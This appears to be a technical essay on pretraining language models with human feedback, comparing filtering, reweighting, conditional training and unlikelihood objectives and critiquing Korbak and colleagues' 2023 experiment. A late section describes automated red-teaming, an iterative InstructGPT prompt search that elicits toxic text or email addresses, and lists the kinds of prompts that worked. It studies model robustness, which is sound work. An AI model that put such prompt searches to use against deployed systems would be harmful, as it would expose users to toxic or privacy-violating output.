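The likely reason is that a network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this with a linear classifier. Giving a data point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. With long enough training on separable data, gradient descent settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and extra copies of a point don't move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021),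 in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account that also covers non-linear networks.

Wang and colleagues blame the weights' fading influence on the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy, also the loss in language modelling, falls exponentially as a classifier becomes more confident. When they replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their influence. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

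These results probably don't apply to most pretraining. A language model that makes one pass over billions of tokens sees most sentences only once, and its loss stays well above zero. The model in Korbak and colleagues' experiments had 124 million parameters for 3.3 billion tokens, far too few to fit everything perfectly. It had to predict some text less accurately to predict other text better, and the loss weights influenced which text it predicted better.

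Byrd and Lipton's own results support this, because they saw strong effects early in training. BERT, a language network that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes, took more than 100 to settle when Byrd and Lipton used extreme weights. Weights keep their effect in pretraining because the model makes few passes over the data and has limited capacity. Having several plausible next words in most contexts would not be enough on its own. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images the wrong label, the network could still fit the training set, and the weights still had little effect.

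*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language models. Its experiment changed only the rule for weighting the loss during pretraining on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. One rule gave each domain a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its recent loss, and kept the average weight at one. Compared with equal weights, this raised scores by 12.13 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.84 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Weights can clearly matter in pretraining, although this experiment weighted whole domains rather than weighting good and bad sentences differently.

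*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) found weaker effects on synthetic tasks. Reweighting the pretraining tasks to spread them more evenly was almost no help for one family of distributions and helped somewhat for another, mainly when the test tasks were very different from the training tasks. The effects may have been weak only because an even spread was not much better for those tasks.

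The problem could still return for text that the model sees repeatedly. If a phone number appears on 500 web pages and each copy has a weight of 0.4, the copies count roughly as much as 200 at full weight, so the model may well memorise the number anyway. Removing every copy is much safer. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of a class changed the classifier's behaviour when reducing the class's weight did not.

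### What filtering costs

Deleting text means either training on less data or repeating what remains. After Korbak and colleagues filtered out toxic text, they had to train on the remaining documents four times. The later passes add no new facts and bring the model closer to fitting its data perfectly.

The filter also changes which kinds of documents remain. With the strict threshold in the toxicity task, a document with one sentence rated 0.9 needs more than 1,150 sentences to pass, even if every other sentence scores zero. The filter therefore removes almost any document of ordinary length that quotes an insult, probably including many novels, court reports and news stories about harassment.

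Errors in the classifier can make this much worse for minority dialects. Suppose 20,000 of a million documents are in a dialect that the classifier tends to rate as more toxic than it is. The filter keeps 25% of all documents but only 5% of these. The dialect's share of the training text falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the model trains on 1,000 different dialect documents instead of 20,000. Training on them four times doesn't recover the vocabulary and topics of the other 19,000.

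The 2021 papers *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* provide evidence of this kind of harm. Korbak and colleagues cite both when they argue that filtering can amplify social biases, and they add that less diverse training data can make a model less robust. The harm may be larger or smaller with current classifiers. RWR reduces the weight of harmless text less when the classifier's error is small. At β = 1, a harmless sentence with a score of 0.01 keeps 99% of its weight, but one with a score of 0.6 loses 45%.

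## What each method would learn with unlimited data

The drawbacks of reweighting and filtering come from limited text and limited network capacity. Each method has a target distribution, which is what a perfect model would learn from unlimited data. Several of the methods have the same target.

For a fixed context (the text so far), let p(x) be the probability that segment x comes next in the training data. A model trained with MLE would learn p(x).

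### From weights to a target

In this context, the average weighted loss of a model with distribution q is

− Σₓ p(x) w(x) log q(x)

Let Z be the sum of p(x)w(x) over all segments. Dividing the loss by Z doesn't change which q is best, and the numbers p(x)w(x)/Z add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. The weighted loss is therefore an ordinary MLE loss on text from this new distribution, and its minimum is at

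q(x) = p(x) w(x) / Z

A segment-level filter gives each segment a weight of 0 or 1, so its target is p(x | R(x) > t), the original distribution restricted to segments that score above the threshold t. RWR's target is p(x) exp(R(x)/β)/Z.

AWR has the same target as RWR if the value estimate V depends only on the text before the next token. V is then the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. In an abusive thread, for example, AWR raises the weights of an insult and a civil reply by the same factor relative to RWR. This affects how a limited network divides its capacity between contexts, but not what a perfect model would learn.

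Conditional training uses the MLE loss on labelled text, so the model learns p(x | label) for each label. After the "good" token, the target is p(x | R(x) ≥ t), the same target as segment-level filtering except for segments that score exactly t. This holds for a segment directly after a "good" token, and in generated prose only the first sentence is in that position.

### Three possible continuations

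Suppose the text so far is "Anyone who believes that", and only three continuations occur in the training data. The continuation "is mistaken" has probability 0.70 and reward 0, "is naive" has probability 0.25 and reward −0.5, and "is an idiot" has probability 0.05 and reward −1. For RWR at β = 1, the weights are 1, 0.607 and 0.368. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.700, 0.152 and 0.018, which sum to Z = 0.870. Dividing each product by Z gives the target.

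| Method | "is mistaken" | "is naive" | "is an idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| RWR, β = 10 | 0.712 | 0.242 | 0.046 |
| RWR, β = 1 | 0.805 | 0.174 | 0.021 |
| RWR, β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Conditional training, t = −0.5 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 0 |
| Conditional training, t = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No value of β reproduces the row for t = −0.5. RWR can't remove the insult without also suppressing the milder remark, because a segment with half the insult's penalty gets the square root of the insult's weight. Reducing "is an idiot" to 0.1% requires a β of about 0.24, which also reduces "is naive" to about 4%. By contrast, a threshold treats all segments above it alike, so "is naive" becomes slightly more common.

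The table also suggests that RWR could achieve little in the 2023 comparison. At the β = 1 that Korbak and colleagues used for toxicity, no weight is below 0.37 and Z is at most 1, so every insult keeps at least 37% of its original probability. Even a perfect model trained on unlimited data could not cut toxicity by more than a factor of 2.7 in any given context. For personal information they used β = 10, which gives a 100-character sentence with one email address a weight of 0.999, so the target is practically the same as for MLE.

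### The link to reinforcement learning

The RWR target is also the optimum of a common form of RLHF, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Here p is the pretrained model, and training adjusts a new model q to maximise

J(q) = Σₓ q(x) R(x) − β KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average reward of the model's output. The second is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, where KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]. Write p\* for the RWR target, p(x) exp(R(x)/β)/Z. Collecting the logarithms gives

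J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p\*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best q is p\*. In the example with β = 1, J is −0.139 for the RWR target, −0.175 for the original distribution and −0.357 for a model that always continues with "is mistaken". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that researchers who treat control as probabilistic inference already knew this result.

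Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. They also discuss yes-or-no preferences, such as never using a curse word, for which the natural target gives forbidden text zero probability and leaves the relative frequencies of all other text unchanged. Conditional training aims at the same target.

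RWR minimises KL(p\*‖q), whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖p\*). Both reach zero if the model matches p\* exactly. If it doesn't, RWR penalises it most for giving too little probability to text that is likely under p\*, and reinforcement learning penalises it most for writing text that is very unlikely under p\*. The result about the optimum may also be a poor guide to real training runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats it as only suggestive, partly because an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

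### Reaching the RWR target with labels

Conditional training can also aim at exactly the RWR target if the developer assigns the labels at random. When R is never positive, exp(R/β) lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Suppose each segment gets "good" with probability exp(R(x)/β) and "bad" otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | good) = p(x) p(good | x) / p(good) = p(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

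With β = 1, out of 1,000 continuations from the example, all 700 cases of "is mistaken" get "good", along with about 152 of the 250 cases of "is naive" and 18 of the 50 cases of "is an idiot". Of these 870 good continuations, 80.5% are "is mistaken", 17.4% are "is naive" and 2.1% are "is an idiot".

The same approach works for any weights with an upper limit, because a developer can divide them by the largest weight and use the results as probabilities. A threshold is equivalent to giving each example a weight of 0 or 1. Labels and non-negative weights can therefore reach the same targets, so any difference between them in experiments must come from the target the developer chose or from how well the model learns it.

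The labelled model also learns from the remaining text at full weight. After "bad", it writes "is naive" 76% of the time and "is an idiot" 24% of the time. Learning this improves what it writes after "good" only to the extent that the two labels share parameters. If they shared none, RWR would learn this target slightly better, because its weights give an effective sample size of about 948, while the random draw leaves 870 examples labelled "good".

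### The optimisation problem that conditioning solves

Conditioning on success doesn't look like an attempt to maximise anything, but Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that it exactly solves an optimisation problem. His setting is an agent that takes actions in a series of states and finally succeeds or fails. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If Q is the probability of success after a given token and V is the probability of success before it, then conditioning on success changes the token's probability from p to

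p × Q / V

Russo measures the size of such a change with the χ² divergence, which is the sum of (q − p)²/p over all tokens. To first order, the conditioned model has the largest gain in success rate of all models within a certain χ² distance of the original. The data determine this distance through action-influence, Russo's term for the variance of Q across tokens divided by V². The limit applies to the average distance over states, weighted toward those that successful runs visit most.

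At every state, the χ² distance between the original and conditioned distributions equals both the action-influence and the expected gain relative to V. The randomly labelled example shows this if each continuation counts as one action and getting the "good" label counts as success. The original distribution succeeds 87.0% of the time and the conditioned one 91.8%, a relative gain of 5.5%. The χ² distance and the action-influence are both 0.055.

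The theorem assumes that the outcome is binary, that one fixed policy generated the data, that success is possible from every state, and that the model learns the conditional distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, conditioning can't reduce the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, an agent chooses equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. After conditioning on success, it picks the better option only 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

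Conditioning limits how much more likely any token can become. Q can't exceed 1, so a token's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V. If 5% of the text that follows some context is good, V is 0.05 and a good continuation becomes at most 20 times as likely. One that began at one in a million is still rare.

Russo extends the theorem to graded rewards between 0 and 1 by treating the reward as the probability of success. If that reward is exp(R/β), his conditioned policy is the RWR target. This policy therefore maximises R minus a KL penalty, and also maximises the chance of a "good" label subject to a χ² limit.

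### Limited data and shared parameters

A real model only approximates its target, and small errors per token add up. For text, Russo shows that the success rates of the learned model and its target differ by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the learned model's excess loss over a whole successful sequence. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token on good sentences of 20 tokens, Δ is 0.2 and the bound is 32 percentage points. If the target contains only good sentences, at least exp(−Δ), or 82%, of the model's output is also good. The actual share may be much higher, but a model whose loss is close to the minimum can still write a fair amount of bad text.

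In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) compare conditioning with filtering when data are limited. They expect conditioning to do better if the runs that filtering discards contain useful information about the environment. However, a conditioned model has to learn behaviour for every level of reward, which may take a larger model and cancel some of the benefit.

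The error bound for conditioning also grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the lowest probability of the requested reward in any state. For labelled text, this means the "good" distribution is hardest to learn in contexts where good text is rare. In a very hostile thread, for example, the model has to generalise from calmer threads.

### Scores for whole documents

The equivalence between filtering and conditional training also fails when the filter scores whole documents, as it did in the experiments by Korbak and colleagues. Suppose each document has two sentences drawn independently from the three continuations above, and the filter keeps documents with an average reward of at least −0.5. An insult followed by "is mistaken" averages exactly −0.5, so it passes. In the filtered data, 3.6% of first sentences are "is an idiot", compared with 5% originally and none under conditional training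 at the same threshold. The model also learns that an insult predicts polite text, because the filter removes any document where the insult isn't followed by a sentence with a perfect reward.

A stricter rule would keep only documents in which every sentence is good, but such documents can be extremely rare. If 5% of sentences are good and they occur independently, a ten-sentence document passes about once in ten trillion times. Real documents are more uniform, so many more would pass. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the same problem for agents. The probability of a high total reward can shrink exponentially with the length of the run, and conditioning then needs exponentially many runs, even if the data contain many examples of each good step.

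Labels on segments avoid this, but a sentence's label doesn't reflect what the sentence leads to. A polite provocation is labeled "good" even if insults nearly always follow it. Unlike conditioning on a good document, conditioning on a good sentence wouldn't make the provocation less likely.

### Wrong labels

With unlimited data, the model learns the classifier's errors perfectly too. Let b be the share of continuations in some context that really are bad. If the classifier gives the wrong label 10% of the time in both directions, the share of bad text after "good" is

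0.1b / [0.1b + 0.9(1 − b)]

At the same error rate, the classifier lets a far larger share of insults into the "good" text when b is high, which is when the developer most needs the label to work. In the example with t = −0.5, b is 5%. Out of 1,000 continuations, the classifier labels 5 of the 50 insults and 855 of the 950 acceptable ones "good", so insults make up 0.6% of the text after "good". In a hostile thread where b is 90%, it labels 90 of the 900 insults and 90 of the 100 acceptable replies "good", so insults make up half of that text.

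Segment-level filtering has the same leakage because it has the same target. RWR is less sensitive to classifier errors at a high β, but only because it already allows more bad text. If the classifier gives one insult in ten a perfect score, the share of insults in the three-continuation example rises from 2.1% to 2.5% at β = 1, and from almost zero to 0.7% at β = 0.1.

These figures assume that errors are equally likely for all text of the same kind, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. If a classifier always misses sarcasm, it gives every sarcastic insult the "good" token, and sarcastic insults become more common after that token than in the original data.

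### Luck and other speakers

Luck matters when a label depends on something the writer doesn't control, such as whether the next person replies politely. It plays no part in a toxicity classifier's label, because the classifier always gives the same sentence the same score.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gambling game. The training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1, another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won the gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could earn 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the model already reproduces the successful runs correctly.

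This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem. The chance of a return of exactly 1 does rise, from 50% to 83%, but that doesn't guarantee a higher average return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a starker example, in which one action always gives a reward of 0.99 and the other gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 always picks the second action. They prove that conditioning on the best achievable return finds the best policy when the environment is deterministic and the data include that return from every starting state.

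RWR also differs from reinforcement learning when rewards depend on luck. RWR weights an action by the average of exp(R/β), while the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the average of R itself. The exponential gives a win far more weight than an equally likely loss. For example, if the only choices are the safe action and the losing gamble, and the gamble is equally likely to pay 1 or −6, which gives the average of −2.5, then at β = 1 RWR puts 33% on the gamble and reinforcement learning puts 3%.

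Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance. Suppose a developer labels an exchange "good" if a remark gets a polite reply. Half of the remarks in the data are gentle and get polite replies 90% of the time, and half are blunt and get them 50% of the time. Given the label "good", the model makes gentle remarks 64% of the time. If it also writes the replies, they are always polite, and the label seems to work perfectly. When a real person replies, only 76% of the replies are polite, compared with 70% in the data. The model has learned to make gentle remarks more often, but also to predict polite replies that it can't bring about.

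Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on an average instead. Their method, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group is independent of how chance events turned out, then labels each run with its group's average reward. In Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, while an agent conditioned on the actual result scored 0.80. A developer could similarly label each remark in a dialogue with the reply people usually give to it, if there are enough similar remarks to estimate the usual reply.

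### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training has no target of the form p(x)w(x)/Z, so none of these equivalences apply to it. Its optimum depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

For a given position, let g be the probability in the training data that a certain token comes next as part of a good segment, and b the probability that it comes next as part of a bad one. The token adds this much to the average loss:

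− g log q − α b log(1 − q)

On its own, this is lowest at q = g/(g + αb). If each continuation in the example were a single token and t were −0.5, no token would appear in both good and bad text. The optimum would then be 0.737, 0.263 and 0, the same as for conditional training.

In the training data, the next word here is always "is". At that position, g is 0.95 and b is 0.05, so with α = 1 the loss is lowest when "is" has a probability of 0.95. The other 5% goes to words that never follow this context in the training data, because the loss does not penalize probability on them. With a strict threshold that makes only 5% of segments good, "is" would get 5% and the other words 95%. Conditional training would give "is" 100% in both cases.

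A real network probably wouldn't go that far, since it can't set the probability in each context separately. But the loss pushes in that direction. More data doesn't remove the push, but a smaller α weakens it. With 5% good segments and α = 0.01, "is" would get 84%. Korbak and colleagues used α = 0.01 when pretraining on code and α = 1 for toxicity and personal information.

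## The 2023 experiment that compared the objectives on language models

Korbak and colleagues pretrained language models with MLE and with five alternatives: conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood, RWR and AWR. Conditional training did best overall, filtering came fairly close, and RWR and AWR did badly. The results for conditional training and filtering look fairly reliable for models of this size. The poor results for RWR and AWR may be due more to the chosen settings than to reweighting itself.

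### Models, data and tuning

Each model has 124 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. It starts from random parameters and trains on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for this size under the scaling laws of the time. The models for toxicity and personal information train on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other material, and those for code style train on 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. The main comparison covers six objectives on three tasks, for a total of 18 models.

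The models had 124 million parameters, which was already small when Korbak and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2023. GPT-3, which they used to measure capability, has about 1,400 times as many. A model with 124 million parameters can write a passable paragraph but can't work as an assistant, so the experiment provides little evidence about how labels or weights would affect an assistant.

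Korbak and colleagues kept GPT-2's original settings except for the learning rate and batch size. They chose these two for each objective and task based on the training loss, trying the same set of values for every objective. They chose β and the other settings specific to one objective in the same way as the threshold t. They show how the results change with t, but not with β. They also report no repeated pretraining runs, so a small difference between two models could be chance.

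### Unprompted text

On toxicity, the MLE model had a misalignment score of 0.0141 and the conditional-training model had 0.0011, about 13 times lower. Both scores are averages over 4,096 samples, so the toxicity probabilities add up to about 58 for MLE and 4.5 for conditional training. A few very toxic samples could account for most of the 4.5, so the factor of 13 is imprecise, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The worst samples also improved, with the expected highest score among 25 samples falling sharply, in some cases by a factor of ten.

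Filtering had the second-best score on toxicity and personal information, and the best on code style. But on personal information and code style, it also produced the models furthest from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity a lot but barely helped on the other two tasks. RWR and AWR scored only slightly better than MLE on misalignment, and both lost capability to a degree that Korbak and colleagues describe as significant.

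Conditional training keeps the bad text and scores each sentence or line separately, whereas filtering removes the bad text and scores whole documents. Korbak and colleagues say that control tokens worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents, so some of the advantage over filtering may come from the finer scoring. The experiment didn't include a filter that gave individual sentences a weight of zero, which would have separated the two effects.

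The paper contradicts itself about the code style results. According to the caption of its main figure, conditional training is strictly optimal on this task, meaning that it beats the other alternatives to MLE on both misalignment and KL divergence. According to the text, filtering has a better misalignment score, and conditional training is only on the Pareto frontier, where no other method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The text is probably right, because it names the method that did better. The results section also opens with the claim that all five alternatives significantly reduce undesirable content, which conflicts with the later statement that RWR and AWR help only slightly.

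For conditional training and filtering, the misalignment score was still falling at the end of training. Korbak and colleagues take this as a sign that more data would reduce it further. That seems likely for somewhat longer runs, but the experiment used only one model size, so it is unclear whether larger models would follow the same curve.

The scorers that evaluated the samples had also rated the training data, and the paper reports no human ratings of the samples or scores from a second toxicity classifier. It is therefore uncertain how much less toxic a human reader would find the text.

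To check that the models weren't getting good scores by repeating harmless text, the experimenters measured the variety of words across 2,048 samples and repetition within each sample. Conditional training reduced variety, as did filtering to a lesser degree, while unlikelihood, RWR and AWR slightly increased repetition. None of these changes was large, so repetitive output doesn't explain the low misalignment scores.

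### Capability tests

On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than MLE in both the toxicity and personal-information tasks. The other methods were less accurate than MLE, especially in the toxicity task, except that unlikelihood matched MLE in the personal-information task.

The toxicity model trained with unlikelihood had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, possibly because its threshold was a toxicity probability of 0.00078. At that threshold, a large share of harmless sentences probably counted as bad, and training pushed down the probability of the ordinary words in them. The personal-information model used a threshold of zero, so only sentences with a detected name, address or similar item counted as bad.

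Conditional training did worse on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs. Every alternative to MLE solved fewer problems than MLE did, although filtering matched it when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. RWR and AWR matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood did worst. The abstract's claim that conditional training maintains performance on downstream tasks therefore holds for the language tests but not for programming.

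The label format may be partly responsible, because on HumanEval the model has to write most lines without the control tokens it saw in training. The test may therefore underestimate what the model learned about programming. HumanEval and the KL measure also give different results for filtering. It had the largest KL penalty on code, but the model trained with it solved as many problems in 100 attempts as the MLE model.

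For GLUE, the experimenters fine-tuned each prose model separately on eight language-understanding tasks, with three restarts per task. The average scores were:

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |
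| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

OpenAI's own GPT-2 small scored 76.0. The standard deviation across restarts was below 1 point for every pretrained model except the two trained with RWR, where it was 1.6 for toxicity and 2.3 for personal information. The differences between MLE and conditional training are therefore within the noise. On the personal-information task, unlikelihood and AWR also match MLE, so learning from scored text need not damage a network's understanding of language.

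The toxicity model trained with RWR stands out for its low average score, only 4.8 points above that of an untrained network, while pretraining with MLE adds 18.7 points. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the RWR model scored 56.4, slightly below the untrained network's 57.8. The comparison is a little unfair to RWR because its fine-tuning settings were chosen in tests on the MLE model, while the untrained network had its own settings. But this probably can't explain the 14-point gap between RWR and MLE.

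### Whether reweighting had a fair test

This result is unlikely to mean that lower weights stop the network from learning. At β = 1, the paper's RWR weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7 and are close to 1 for most sentences, so the model should have learned nearly as much from the corpus as it would have under MLE.

The batch size is a better explanation. In the toxicity task, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024 sequences instead of 64 with the same number of training tokens, so they made a sixteenth as many parameter updates. The page for *keen_clarke*, the released toxicity model trained with RWR, lists 3,147 training steps. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 64 would have allowed about 50,000. AWR used the same large batch with twice the learning rate, which may have partly made up for having fewer updates. That would fit its smaller drop in GLUE performance.

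The strength of the weights is also uncertain. The paper gives β = 1 for this model, but the configuration of *keen_clarke* on the same page gives β = 10. At β = 10, a sentence with a toxicity of 1 keeps a weight of 0.905, so a model that fit the weighted loss perfectly would still have at least 90.5% of the original toxicity in any given context. That would lower MLE's score of 0.0141 to about 0.0128 at best, ignoring any effect of one sentence on the next. Either the paper's table is wrong, or the released model is not the one in the table.

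If β was 10, the toxicity result for RWR is mostly a comparison of MLE at two batch sizes. Even at β = 1, the weights are mild enough for batch size to be the main difference between RWR and MLE.

In the other two tasks, where RWR used β = 10, the weighting was even weaker. A 40-character line of code with one style violation has a weight of 0.998, and the 100-character sentence with one email address has a weight of 0.999. Reducing the sentence's weight to 0.37 would require β = 0.01, one thousandth of the value used.

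AWR had somewhat stronger settings for these tasks. For personal information it used β = 0.1, so the sentence with the email address gets a weight of about 0.90 if the value estimate is close to zero. For code style it used β = 1, and the line with one violation gets a weight of about 0.98. The configuration of *vigor-awr*, the released AWR model for code style, has the same β as the paper, so the mismatch in the toxicity model doesn't affect every run.

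These numbers hold only if the training code uses the rewards as the paper defines them. In the notes published with the code, Korbak and colleagues also define the scores per character and mention no rescaling. If the loss function multiplied the scores by a large number before taking the exponential, the experiment would have been a stronger test of reweighting.

There is some reason to suspect that the code differed from the formula. With weights this close to 1, RWR on personal information should have behaved almost like MLE, especially as both used the same learning rate and a batch size of 64. Its GLUE average was indeed only 2 points lower than MLE's, within the variation between restarts. But the paper describes the loss of capability from RWR and AWR as significant without exempting this task.

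One possible cause is an untrained value head. The published notes describe RWR as AWR with α = 1. With this setting, the paper's formula stops training the value estimates but still subtracts them from the rewards. Unless the code handles α = 1 separately, RWR would have used the output of a head that never learned to predict rewards. At β = 10 this would probably do little harm, because an estimate would have to be off by about 1 to change a weight by 10%.

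The tuning procedure counts somewhat in the experimenters' favour. They selected the large batch for RWR and AWR by tuning, and used the same procedure to select a batch size of 64 for the other objectives. They may also have tried smaller values of β and found them worse.

Even so, results for a stronger setting would have been useful. At β = 0.1, RWR nearly removes the worst insults but barely affects most other text, so it might have reduced toxicity a lot with few downsides. Its target would still have differed from that of conditional training, which gave the "good" token only to the safest 5% or so of sentences. Filtering is also a form of reweighting, and it did well in this experiment. The results are therefore evidence against the particular settings used for RWR and AWR, but only weak evidence against reweighting in general.

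### Prompts designed to provoke bad output

A model that writes clean text without a prompt may still respond to an insult with an insult. Korbak and colleagues tested for this with automated red-teaming, a search for prompts that produce bad output. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote the prompts.

The attack starts with a pool of prompts. For toxicity, these come from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. For the other tasks, the experimenters wrote them by hand. The model under test writes 512 replies to each prompt, and the prompt's score is the average misalignment of the replies. The attack then picks four prompts, strongly favoring high scorers, and gives them to InstructGPT as examples for writing new ones. It collects 20 completions in each round and adds them to the pool. The experimenters ran ten rounds and repeated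 the procedure ten times for each model.

After ten rounds, conditional training and filtering generally had the lowest average scores over the pool. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training's scores remained up to ten times lower than MLE's. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Every other alternative to MLE was significantly more robust than MLE in all three tasks.

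The model trained with unlikelihood also did unusually well on a fixed set of challenging prompts, so its success on toxicity wasn't just an accident of the search. But the same model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Some of its robustness may come from a general loss of ability to continue a passage, since a model that can't follow what an insult is about will have trouble replying with another.

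None of the methods made the models secure. The average scores rose through all ten rounds without clearly leveling off, so a longer attack would probably have found prompts that scored even higher. The experimenters had also tuned the attack to get the highest scores from the MLE model. Although the attack adapts to each model as it runs, tuning its settings against another model might have exposed more of that model's weaknesses.

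The average over the pool is not the best measure of security, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The paper lists some of the worst prompts for each task, and the highest average scores among them were:

| Task | MLE | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On toxicity, conditional training was much safer than MLE even against the worst prompt, and the highest score listed for unlikelihood was only 0.008. On the other two tasks, the worst prompt for conditional training scored higher than the worst prompt for MLE.

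For personal information, the worst prompt was a list of five invented email addresses. The replies contained about one detected item for every 17 characters, which suggests that the model continued the list. A "good" token at the start of the prompt has to counteract a very strong pattern right before the reply. All three prompts listed for conditional training were such lists, and each scored higher than any prompt listed for MLE.

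This doesn't show that conditional training made the model more likely to write email addresses. The MLE model's worst prompts were different, with the word "Twitter" and a colon at the top, and the paper doesn't report how that model responds to the email lists. The search could easily miss those lists because it favors high-scoring prompts so strongly that it tends to produce variations on the first good one it finds. For personal information, a prompt that scored 0.01 higher than another was about 22,000 times as likely to become an example for InstructGPT. Testing each model on the worst prompts found for the other would have shown which was more vulnerable.

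The code-style scores are even harder to interpret, because they count violations in both the prompt and the reply. The worst prompt for conditional training was a line of ten assignments joined by semicolons, with no spaces. It scored 0.71, but much of that may come from the attacker's own code. The next two prompts scored 0.37 and 0.34 for conditional training, against 0.34 and 0.33 for MLE, so the large difference between the two methods depends on a single prompt.

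### Labels from the start or only near the end

Developers usually pretrain a model with MLE and adjust its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using feedback throughout pretraining, the experimenters took MLE models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data and fine-tuned them on the rest with each of the five alternative objectives. They retuned the learning rate and batch size for these runs and kept the data in the same order.

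Conditional training from the start gave the lowest misalignment scores. On personal information, it reached 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when fine-tuning used half the tokens and 0.0023 when it used the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues describe pretraining with labels as two to three times more effective than the shorter fine-tuning, but the ratio of 0.0023 to 0.0013 is only 1.8. The gap was also clear on toxicity.

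Using labels from the start also made models more robust to red-teaming. In the personal information task, the attack needed ten rounds to raise the fully labelled model's score to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one. The fully labelled models did better in every task than those fine-tuned on the last tenth of the tokens, and usually better than those fine-tuned on half the tokens.

The paper describes the shorter fine-tuning as 300 million tokens in some places and 330 million in others. In the comparison of scores, it attributes the result of 0.0023 to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the entire training budget and must be a mistake for about 330 million. The version that Korbak and colleagues published at ICML has the same error.

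The claims about code style are also slightly inconsistent. The introduction says that feedback during pretraining gives equal or better alignment across the three tasks, while the later discussion says it is always better, and typically dramatically so. But that discussion reports a significant gap only for toxicity and personal information, so the advantage on code style was probably small.

The researchers explain the gap with what they call the fresh start hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They admit they don't have strong evidence for it. The hypothesis fits earlier findings that large language models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and that larger models are more resistant. But those findings may not carry over to fine-tuning that directly rewards the model for changing its behaviour.

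The experiment also can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the start of pretraining from the effect of giving more of it. The fully labelled model was trained with labels on about 3.3 billion tokens, and the fine-tuned models with labels on half or a tenth of that. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. A better test of the hypothesis would compare the model fine-tuned on half the tokens with a labelled model halfway through pretraining. Both would have been trained on the same number of labelled tokens, although the fine-tuned model would have had more training overall.

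Fine-tuning with control tokens had a further disadvantage, because adding the two new tokens temporarily lowered performance. The drop lasted for about 100 million tokens of training, around a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. Part of the gap at 10% may therefore reflect the time needed to learn the new tokens. This should matter less in the longer runs, where the gap was smaller but still present.

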